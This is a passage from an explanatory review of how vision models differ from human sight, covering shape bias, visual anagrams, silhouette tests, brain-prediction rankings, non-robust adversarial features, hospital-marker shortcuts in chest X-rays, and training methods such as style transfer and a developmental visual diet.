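The human sensitivity data came from separate experiments in the 1970s, so the match is unlikely to be a result of tuning the blur to the benchmark. Part of the gap between people and models came from a difference in the visual information available to each. But "human-like" has a narrower meaning here, because blurred CLIP resembles a person who glimpses a small picture. People who look for longer see finer detail and make fewer errors. Many of the errors they still make come from lapses of attention, so error consistency becomes a poor measure of how they see.

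Blurring the images lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, and shrinking them lowered it by three points, so CLIP had been using some of the detail that these filters removed. The loss also brought its accuracy level with people's, which made a higher error consistency (κ) possible. Wolff's team calculated the highest κ that any model could achieve on this test at each level of accuracy. This limit peaks at 0.674, when accuracy is 67%, and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%.

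They believe the trade-off has a cause beyond the arithmetic of κ, since a model more accurate than people must use features that people do not, and should then make different errors. That is plausible where the extra accuracy comes from fine texture, but less convincing as a general rule. A model could also beat people who see each image for only a fifth of a second by using the same features more precisely and without lapses of attention.

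As the blur got stronger, shape bias kept rising, but error consistency, the other measure of likeness, peaked and then fell. A model's shape bias may rise only because it answers by texture less often, as with Hermann's rotation-trained network, so CLIP's shape bias of 0.96 does not mean that it handles shape as people do.

### One set of tiles, two animals

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test on which a model cannot score well merely by ignoring texture. Each *visual anagram* consists of 16 square tiles that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The two pictures contain the same patches of surface and the same pieces of edge, and differ only in how the tiles are arranged.

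The team made the tiles with an image generator, which starts from random noise and cleans it up in small steps. At each step, the program calculated one correction to make the picture look more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. It then rearranged the second correction to match the first arrangement, added the two together and applied the result. After many steps, the same tiles could form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

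There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. The *configural shape score* is

pairs with both pictures named correctly / all pairs.

A model that answers "wolf" to both arrangements scores zero for the pair. Random guessing among nine animals would get both right in about 1.2% of pairs (1 in 81).

The 86 models' scores varied widely, even among models that were equally good at classifying ordinary photographs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while a transformer of the same size from the SigLIP family, which learns from images and captions, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were similar, at 76.4% and 75.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and a version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, scored 61.1%. The best models came close to people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

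A high shape bias did not guarantee a high configural shape score. Doshi and colleagues looked at three ways to raise shape bias: training on stylised images, adversarial training, and *sparsity*, which lets only the most active units in each layer pass on their values. All three raised it substantially but improved the configural shape score slightly or not at all. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

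The configural shape score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with models' performance on noisy images (0.81 against 0.62) and with how much they relied on the object instead of its background (0.76 against 0.32).

A model might pass the anagram test without using the whole arrangement if it could identify the animal from the seams between tiles. To check this, the team tested BagNets, networks that collect evidence from small patches, at most 33 pixels wide, and cannot relate distant ones. BagNets classified 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored only 1.4% to 5.5% on the anagrams, so the seams alone reveal very little about the animal.

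The team also changed how the transformers process images. A transformer divides an image into small patches, and its *attention* steps let each patch draw on information from the others. When the team let patches in DINOv2's middle layers draw only on neighbours one or two patches away, the configural shape score dropped sharply. When they blocked those neighbours and left only more distant patches, the score hardly changed. The label-trained transformer depended less on distant patches. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) later found that models with high scores preserve the positions of the parts into their deeper layers and add information from elsewhere in the image to the description of each part.

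These experiments are good evidence that some current models use the arrangement of parts, but weaker evidence of why. All nine categories are animals, and each pair counts for 1.4 percentage points of the score. The pictures also look like paintings. SigLIP's training data from the web probably included many more paintings than ImageNet, which the other transformer was trained on, so familiarity with the style could account for some of SigLIP's lead.

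### When only the outline is left

Models have more trouble with a picture that shows only an outline than with an anagram, which keeps the animal's eyes, legs and fur. In the journal *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes the main conditions: black silhouettes with no internal detail, patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal detail but not its usual outline.

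None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. Lead researcher He told reporters that today's models resemble people less than is often assumed, even though they learn from huge numbers of photographs taken by people. According to ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026), the networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape was available.

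In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that these networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail.

Those answers are less absurd than they sound, because all three are among ImageNet's 1,000 labels and a surface covered in little crosses looks somewhat like each of them. The crosses also conflict with the outline, as the textures in cue-conflict images do, so the answers may reflect a preference for the pattern. The plain silhouettes are better evidence of a weakness with shape because they contain no conflicting pattern. The press accounts give the direction of these results but no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how far the best networks trailed people.

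The other tests of outlines gave similar results. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, a paper from the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, describes an experiment in which 50 people and over a thousand models had to recognise objects from disconnected pieces of their outlines. People remained highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most of the models performed near chance. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment of this kind with 50 people, 1,038 networks and 12 categories, including bananas and shovels.

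Models that learned from images and text were more human-like overall in Kato and He's study, according to dpa-AFX, but they lost this advantage when the team disrupted the overall shape or showed it alone. That seems to conflict with the anagram results, where models of this kind did best. Solving the anagrams may depend on relating one recognisable part to another, such as an eye to an ear, whereas a silhouette has hardly any recognisable parts to relate. If so, "holistic shape" covers at least two abilities, and current models have made more progress with one than with the other.

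### Do more accurate networks resemble the brain less?

Neuroscientists use object-recognition networks to predict how a brain responds to pictures. They record neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps it recognise objects. They then fit a weighted sum of the network's internal values to each neuron's responses, and check whether it predicts the responses to new images. In the 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting neurons' responses, which suggested that engineers would explain human vision as a by-product of building better classifiers.

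Linsley, Feng and Serre argue in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (2025) that as networks have become more accurate at classifying images, they have begun to get worse at predicting how neurons respond. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of these predictions, networks improved until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have generally explained less.

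The reversal also appeared when the team compared hundreds of networks from a library that covers a decade of computer vision. They measured accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet that allows several labels per picture and on which people have also been tested. About 30% of the networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, was no better at predicting the neurons' responses than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

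The same group compared which parts of a photograph matter to people and to networks. People playing an online game called ClickMe marked the regions that would help a computer recognise the object. The team then calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect each network's decision, and correlated the resulting maps with the human ones. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training matched best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. The match fell steeply among networks more accurate than this one. Linsley and colleagues attribute the fall to the networks' use of features such as background textures and statistics of the whole image.

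The two findings support each other, since one concerns neurons in monkeys and the other people's choices. The cause is less certain. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and larger training sets predicted neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, the team found no design choice that explained the differences, whether the number of weights, the type of network or the variety of its training data. The pixel maps can also be noisier for some kinds of network than for others, which could account for some of the apparent disagreement with people.

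Evidence from models' answers is more favourable to the newer models. Linsley and colleagues themselves note that in many earlier experiments, networks' decisions and even their errors became more like people's as accuracy rose. Before Imagen, the best scores on model-vs-human came from very large models trained on huge, varied datasets. CLIP came closest to people in Burgert's experiments with shuffled and smoothed photographs, and models that learned from captions or without labels did best on the anagrams.

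Models have therefore become less human-like in some ways and more human-like in others. Past a certain accuracy, the networks in Linsley's comparisons matched neurons less well and relied on different parts of the picture from people. Over much the same period, models that learned from captions gave answers closer to people's on several tests. These findings are compatible because a model may reach the same answer as a person from different evidence. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that agrees with people now will still agree with them when conditions change.

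Wolff's, Doshi's and Linsley's measurements do not cover the large multimodal assistants of 2026, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Linsley and colleagues mention GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 2 as systems that can solve hard problems yet fail at ones people find trivial, but the networks they measured were classifiers. Many assistants with published designs pass each picture through an image model of the CLIP or SigLIP type before a language model produces the answer. Such an assistant might inherit SigLIP's success with anagrams, or it might lose some of it, because the language model can weight the visual information differently, much as the last layers of the older networks did with shape.

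## Why do the best features for a machine differ from those people use?

Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it can favour a slightly more predictive feature over one that would work better when conditions change. A small calculation shows how this can lead a model to ignore shape.

### When texture beats shape

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs, and the two are equally common. Shape alone points to the right animal in 90% of the photographs and texture alone in 95%, and their errors are unrelated. When shape and texture agree, the model has nothing to choose. They disagree in 14% of the photographs: texture is right and shape wrong in 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10), and shape is right and texture wrong in 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05). Following texture therefore settles about two disagreements in three correctly. The most accurate rule follows texture every time and scores 95%, so shape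 never affects the answer. (Real evidence comes in degrees, so a real network would still use shape where the texture was unclear.)

Now suppose that in use, perhaps because of a dirty lens, texture becomes no better than a coin toss on a share p of the images, while shape works as well as before. Following texture then scores

0.95(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.95 − 0.45p.

Suppose texture alone identifies 95% of objects correctly when it is reliable and 50% when it fails, while shape alone identifies 90% in both cases. If texture fails in a fraction p of images, shape is more accurate once p exceeds 0.05/0.45, or one in nine. At p = 0.2, following texture scores 86% and following shape scores 90%. A model that could detect when texture had failed, and followed shape only then, would score 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 94%.

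Switching is only as good as the model's ability to detect the failure. If it detected half the failures and never switched by mistake, it would score 90%, no better than shape alone. Texture can also be less accurate than chance. If someone swapped the textures of cats and dogs, texture would give the right answer on only 5% of the altered images, and shape would be more accurate overall once more than one image in 18 was altered.

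If the training photographs had contained the same failures at p = 0.2, a model unable to detect them would have scored best by relying on shape, so ordinary training would have favoured shape. The designer needs to impose a preference for shape only to protect against changes missing from the training data.

### Useful features and robust features

Some features that predict labels are too faint for people to notice. Researchers found them through *adversarial examples*, images altered so slightly that people see no difference, although a classifier changes its answer. In one well-known case, a network labeled a picture "panda" before the alteration and "gibbon" after it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were responding to patterns that really do predict the labels, whereas many researchers had blamed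 flaws in the networks, such as fitting noise in the training images.

They treat a feature as a rule f that gives each image x a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, the label y is +1 for one, say cats, and −1 for the other. A feature is *useful* if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all images. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature points to the correct class. (The team also rescales every feature to the same spread, so that multiplying f by ten does not make it more useful.) A useful feature is *robustly useful* if

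E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where δ is any change to the image within a set limit, usually one too small to see. For each image, the formula takes the change that does the most damage. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but *non-robust*, or fragile.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose each pixel's brightness, measured relative to normal, varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 pixels of one ear average +0.1 in pictures of cats and −0.1 in pictures of dogs. A feature that adds up these pixels and divides by 10 averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign identifies the animal correctly 84% of the time. Another 10,000 pixels elsewhere in the picture carry a faint speckle. In cats, each of these pixels is on average 0.01 brighter or darker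 than normal, in a fixed pattern, and in dogs the pattern is reversed. A feature that adds the pixels that are brighter in cats, subtracts those that are darker, and divides by 100 has the same averages and standard deviation as the first, so it is also right 84% of the time.

Suppose someone changes every pixel by 0.02, a fiftieth of its normal variation, in whichever direction does the most harm. For a cat, the average of the ear feature drops by 100 × 0.02/10, from 1 to 0.8. The average of the speckle feature drops by 10,000 × 0.02/100, from 1 to −1, so it now indicates "dog". The speckle feature is fragile because it sums tiny amounts of evidence from many pixels, so tiny changes to those pixels add up too.

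The most accurate classifier for unaltered pictures gives the two features equal weight and is right 92% of the time. On the altered pictures it scores only 44%, whereas the ear alone scores 84% and 79%. *Adversarial training* moves a model towards features like the ear by minimising

E[max over δ of error(x + δ, y)],

the average error after the worst permitted change. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as imposing a preference about features on the training, which makes it a form of regularisation. The preference comes from people, who decide which changes to an image should not matter.

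### A training set of wrong labels

To test whether fragile features predict real labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looked wrong. They altered the pixels of each photograph slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as another class they had chosen, then labelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

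In one version they chose the new class at random, so the visible features no longer predicted the label. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a "cat". The visible features then predicted the new labels perfectly but predicted the wrong class on ordinary photographs. The team used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
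|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Trained on altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Trained on altered pictures, new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is the more remarkable, because a network that had learned to call anything dog-shaped a "cat" would get ordinary dogs wrong. The new network could recognise an ordinary dog only by using whatever the tiny alterations had added to the pictures labelled "dog", so ordinary dog photographs had to contain it too.

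The team also used an adversarially trained network to make pictures that contained, as far as possible, only the features that network used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was considerably harder to fool than usual. They concluded that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

### What the critics changed

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, along with the replies in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh showed that random relabelling leaves a loophole, because a small alteration towards "cat" can also very slightly strengthen a visible cat feature, and a network might learn from that across thousands of pictures. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but note that under the fixed relabelling rule, the visible features are tied to the wrong class.

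Eric Wallace objected that the new network was merely copying the old one, whose knowledge had leaked into the labels. The team replied that this restates their own hypothesis. If the old network had relied on patterns that mean nothing in ordinary photographs, copying them would not have helped the new network on the test.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is a more damaging reply. Nakkiran made alterations that fooled the network they were designed for at least 98% of the time but fooled newly trained networks less than 2% of the time. When he repeated the fixed relabelling with these alterations, the new network classified under 3% of ordinary photographs correctly. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of one network and contain nothing that predicts real labels. Engstrom's team reply that they never claimed otherwise, and that their argument holds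 as long as some alterations use predictive features.

Nakkiran also repeated the experiment with standard alterations. With one limit on the size of the alterations, the new network followed the fragile features on 33% of ordinary photographs and the visible ones on 27%. With another limit, the figures were 24% and 40%. Networks learned from fragile features in both cases, but whether they followed them more often than visible ones depended on the limit, so there is reason for some caution about how strongly networks prefer fragile features.

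The formal definition also has a weakness. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary images. For example, one could add to the ear feature a term that is zero in every real photograph but large when someone alters a few pixels. The formula counts the sum as a useful fragile feature, although only the ear predicts anything. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes such mixtures. The relabelling experiment is better evidence than the definition it relies on, because it rules out these mixtures as the explanation for its own results. A network that learned such a mixture from pictures of dogs labelled "cat" would associate the dog's ear with "cat" and fail the test.

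Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether fragile features help with anything besides predicting labels. They made pictures containing only robust or only fragile features and trained networks on them in four ways: predicting labels, matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of a classifier fitted to a network trained the same way on normal photographs.

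On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of normal accuracy under every training method, while fragile ones fell to 31% under the worst method. In earlier work by Ilyas's team, which trained only on labels, the two kinds scored almost the same. Li's team describes fragile features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

That test is demanding, because a speckle might predict "cat" perfectly but not help fill in a missing patch. The result therefore doesn't refute the finding that fragile features predict labels, but it does suggest that people's features are useful for more purposes, which could be one reason people have them. Li and colleagues also weakened the case for a purely data-based explanation. They found that networks trained in the ordinary way on "robust" pictures did badly against a stronger attack, and in one test got only 12.4% of the altered images right.

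Newer work mostly accepts that adversarial examples have more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates alterations that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a cause. In superposition, a layer of the network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim about fragile features to medical images. Of the two networks it compared on images of organs, the robust one relied on regions that made more anatomical sense.

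*Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether fragile features can mislead a network on unaltered pictures. It identifies a set of ordinary test photographs on which adversarially trained models do better than standard ones. Any two models will differ on some photographs, so this alone is weak evidence that fragile features cause the standard models' errors. If they do, they can reduce accuracy even when no one is trying to fool the model.

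### Hospital markings

A feature can also predict the label only because of how the images were collected. Some of the best-documented cases involve chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on images from both sources and from Indiana. Pneumonia was reported in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so knowing which hospital an image came from helped greatly in predicting its label.

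The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861. In about 73% of pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranked them correctly. In another 25%, both images came from the same hospital, and the rule did no better than chance.

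Networks correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

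A network trained to detect pneumonia using images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Within each hospital, where an image's source could not help identify pneumonia, the AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. On images from Indiana it was 0.815, but that figure is imprecise because Indiana had 39 cases of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues tested the cause by changing how common pneumonia was in the training images from each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from these hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the hospital became a strong predictor of the label, and the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

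Many early COVID-19 training sets took all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that they lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the models' prediction for each image toward the other's label. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the picture shifted predictions toward COVID-19, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

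Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave's team found that a difference in patients' positioning carried over from one collection to the other, so part of the performance that remained on the second collection may also have come from shortcuts. Zech's team note that patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube in their X-rays, because the tube is the treatment. A model that looks for the tube may score well at every hospital, yet miss an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

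Collecting data more carefully helps more reliably than collecting more of it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a widely shared dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, still lists positioning and text on the image among common shortcuts, and notes that adding data does not necessarily help.

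### Three reasons to distrust a feature, or not

People ignore hospital markings, faint speckles and many other features for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. *Accidents of the dataset*, like the metal token, predict the label only in images collected in a particular way. *Fragile patterns*, like those in the relabelling experiment, also predict the label in new photographs, but a tiny change can reverse them. *Stable patterns* keep predicting the label when the source or condition of the images changes, but people cannot see them or have never learned to use them. For example, birds with four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three, see real contrasts in one another's plumage that are invisible to us. Some features in medical images may also be stable patterns.

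The formula for robustness does not identify accidental features. The metal token counts as robust because no invisible change to the pixels can remove it, so adversarial training would not lead a network to abandon it. A designer can find accidental features by testing on images from other sources, and fragile patterns by making small changes to the image. A feature that passes both tests is probably stable, but only for uses similar to the tests, as the chest tube shows.

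Human judgement is a convenient but sometimes misleading way to filter features. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021), which found that COVID-19 models did badly on X-rays from unfamiliar sources, defines a confounding feature as any that a person would clearly rule out. That definition works for a metal token. But ruling out everything that people find strange would also discard the stable patterns, and it would keep the chest tube if the person checking the model thought a tube was a reasonable sign of a collapsed lung.

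### Artefacts that may be worth keeping

The philosopher Cameron Buckner doubts that strange features must be either real patterns or noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he accepts that fragile features are more than noise in one training set, because they help predict labels in new images. He also notes that people can see some of what fools a network. When experimenters asked people to guess which label a computer would give an adversarial image, they did better than chance on most images.

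Buckner's third possibility is an *artefact*, a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A train's horn, for example, seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. Someone who did not know about this Doppler effect would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed, but someone who understood it could work out the train's speed. Weather forecasters use the same effect to track storms. A network's layers might likewise produce patterns that exist in neither the cat nor the dog but still carry information about which one is present.

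Buckner connects machine features to an old puzzle about which features science may rely on. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so the evidence alone cannot explain why we expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had given people a sense of which things are alike that was reliable enough for our ancestors to survive. Fragile features lack that evolutionary support, but Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity. Buckner argues that networks might lead science to useful features that human perception would never suggest.

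The argument gives designers a reason to investigate a strange feature before deleting it, but not to rely on it. Buckner recommends finding out which networks and training choices produce a feature, and trusting it more if very different methods produce it independently. By that standard, the evidence on fragile features is mixed. Ilyas's team found that alterations made for one type of network often fool others, which suggests that the networks share features. Li's team confirmed this for networks trained on labels, but found that the alterations worked poorly on networks trained by a different method. Some of these features may therefore be artefacts of learning from labels.

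### What makes a label correct

Whether a designer should care that people ignore a feature depends partly on what makes the label correct. Some labels are correct because of how people use words. A thing is a mug because competent speakers, given a good look and the relevant facts, would call it one. Suppose a model has learned to recognise mugs by a faint pattern in their glaze, and it calls a tin mug a bowl. People would call it a mug, and no further test could prove the model right, because the glaze was only a stand-in for the features people use.

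Measurement determines other labels. Suppose a model detects cancer from the fine grain of a scan in which radiologists see nothing. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of the tissue, can show that the model was right and the radiologists were wrong. The radiologists' not having used the grain is then no argument against using it.

The boundary between the two kinds of label is slightly blurred. People have to read a biopsy too, and doctors decide by convention where some diseases begin. One person's answer after a 200-millisecond glimpse also doesn't establish usage. But when a model and people keep disagreeing, well-informed human judgement is the standard for what counts as a mug, whereas for cancer it is one source of evidence, and a biopsy can show that it is wrong.

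COVID-19 on a chest X-ray is a harder case because the same image can have both kinds of label. In part of DeGrave and colleagues' data, the labels came from laboratory tests, so an image could be labelled positive even if it looked normal. The team also tried counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. With the laboratory labels, a model could in principle use a pattern that no radiologist uses to detect infections that radiologists miss. Those detections would count as errors under the radiologists' labels, where the pattern could at best help the model predict what a radiologist would write.

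The distinction therefore applies to the question a model has to answer, not to the type of image. A laboratory can check whether a patient has the virus, but whether an X-ray shows what radiologists call signs of COVID-19 depends largely on radiologists' practice. Designers can easily train a model on labels for the second question and then present it as answering the first.

The pneumonia labels in Zech's data had the same ambiguity. They came from radiologists' written reports, and the system for Mount Sinai counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so it applied the label more readily than the others did. Part of what the network learned from the hospital may have been this difference in labelling rather than in disease. That would have helped it predict the labels but not find infected lungs.

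Even when we know which kind of label a model learns to predict, we still need to test whether it relies on accidental correlations. When DeGrave's team switched from the laboratory label to the radiologist's, their models still lost much of their performance at new hospitals. A left-right marker on an X-ray is a bad guide to both the virus and the radiologist's opinion.

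## Does training a model to rely on shape make it more reliable?

Designers can push a model to prefer shape by making texture useless during training. Geirhos and colleagues tried this in the paper that reported the networks' preference for texture. The retrained network relied on shape far more often and classified many distorted images more accurately, an improvement they attributed to its reliance on shape. Later researchers mostly agree that this kind of training helps but dispute the explanation. If reliance on shape makes models robust, designers should increase it by any method that works, but if the robustness comes from the variety of the training pictures, a higher shape bias may not help and may even reduce accuracy.

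### Repainting the photographs

Geirhos's team repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. A lemur's outline, for example, stayed largely visible, but brushstrokes unrelated to the label replaced its fur.

This kind of style transfer is faster than the one behind the cue-conflict pictures. Each filter in a network gives a response X at every position in the photograph. The program calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these responses, does the same for the painting to get μ′ and σ′, and computes

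X′ = σ′(X − μ)/σ + μ′.

Another network turns the new responses into a picture. Each filter's responses now have the same average and spread as they did for the painting, but a filter that responded most strongly at the lemur's ear still does, so the picture keeps the original layout.

A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. In the repainted pictures, small patches were no longer enough to identify the object. A BagNet limited to patches nine pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones when it was trained and tested on those.

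The team then compared four ways of training a ResNet-50. In the table, the detection score measures, out of 100, how well each network drew boxes around objects in another set of photographs, Pascal VOC. The corruption score summarises errors on ImageNet-C, a test with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. None of the networks had trained on these kinds of damage.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Detection | Corruption score (lower is better) |
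|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network with a shape bias of 81% was trained only on repainted pictures. It lost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and did not improve in detection or in the average corruption score. It handled noise better than the ordinary network but did worse on most kinds of blur and much worse on brightened pictures. The improvements came from training on repainted pictures and ordinary photographs together, which reduced errors for 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption.

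The network with an 81% shape bias did worse than we would expect if shape bias were enough to make a network robust. Its low accuracy on ordinary photographs probably lowered its score, since a network that often fails on clean pictures will also fail on damaged ones. On a separate set of distortions, the 81% network beat the ordinary network on everything except blur. The mixed networks also had an advantage unrelated to shape, because they started from a network already trained on ImageNet and were then trained for longer.

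### Line drawings and sparse activity

Line drawings remove all texture. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) used a program to turn photographs from the ten-category STL-10 dataset into line drawings. They trained a small ResNet to label the drawings, then the colour photographs. It reached 73.6% accuracy on photographs, compared with 68.8% for a network that had never trained on drawings, and it classified cue-conflict images by shape more often.

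The order of training was critical. A network trained on photographs first and drawings second scored 13.4% on photographs, little better than guessing, because the second stage had overwritten most of what it had learned in the first.

Starting with drawings helped most when there were few photographs to learn from. The network needed only 70% of the STL-10 photographs to match the accuracy of ordinary training on all of them. On the much larger ImageNet, the same approach raised another network's accuracy only from 67.9% to 68.8%. Starting with pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso also adds a stage of training but helped less than drawings did, so the extra stage might explain some of the gains but probably not all of them. The experiments suggest that drawings are a good way to begin, but they tested accuracy, detection and the labelling of regions in a scene, not resistance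 to noise or fog.

Another method, sparsity, changes the network instead of the pictures. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) describes a step called Top-K, which keeps the K largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the values 5, 1, 4 and 2 become 5, 0, 4 and 0. Adding this step raises shape bias, whether it is added during training or to a network that has already been trained.

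The paper also reports greater robustness, but only to misleading textures and changes of style. Shape bias already measures something similar, so this is weak evidence that the method would help in fog. Setting values to zero also discards information, so a designer would need to check how it affects performance on ordinary photographs.

### Training on an infant's view

Infants' sight is blurry at first, with little contrast or colour, while networks usually train on sharp photographs throughout. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined decades of measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 into a *developmental visual diet* (DVD). Under this diet, the training pictures start out blurry, grey and low in contrast and gradually become clear, while the test pictures are always clear.

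To imitate poor acuity, the program blurs a picture w pixels wide by

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w/(100x) pixels,

where x is the acuity. An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur is then about 9 pixels. At normal acuity, 20/20, it is 0.3 pixels.

For contrast, the program breaks each picture into striped patterns of different widths and deletes every pattern weaker than

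T = P_max β(1 − C)/max(t/λ, 1).

P_max is the strength of the strongest pattern, and C is contrast sensitivity at t months of age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how severe the deletion is at birth and how quickly it eases. As C approaches 1, T approaches 0 and the program keeps the whole picture. For colour, the program blends a grey version of the picture with the original, using more of the original as the simulated child gets older.

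Lu's team chose three variants from a range of settings. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape bias, and DVD-B balances the two. The variants differ partly in how fast the simulated child ages. When each pass through the training pictures covers fewer months of simulated age, the network spends longer on immature vision. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories.

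| Training | Months per pass | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.83 | 58.7% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.90 | shown only in a graph |

DVD-P doubled the shape bias and gained two points of accuracy, so a large increase in shape bias does not have to reduce accuracy. DVD-B increased shape bias further and lost 4.3 points of accuracy.

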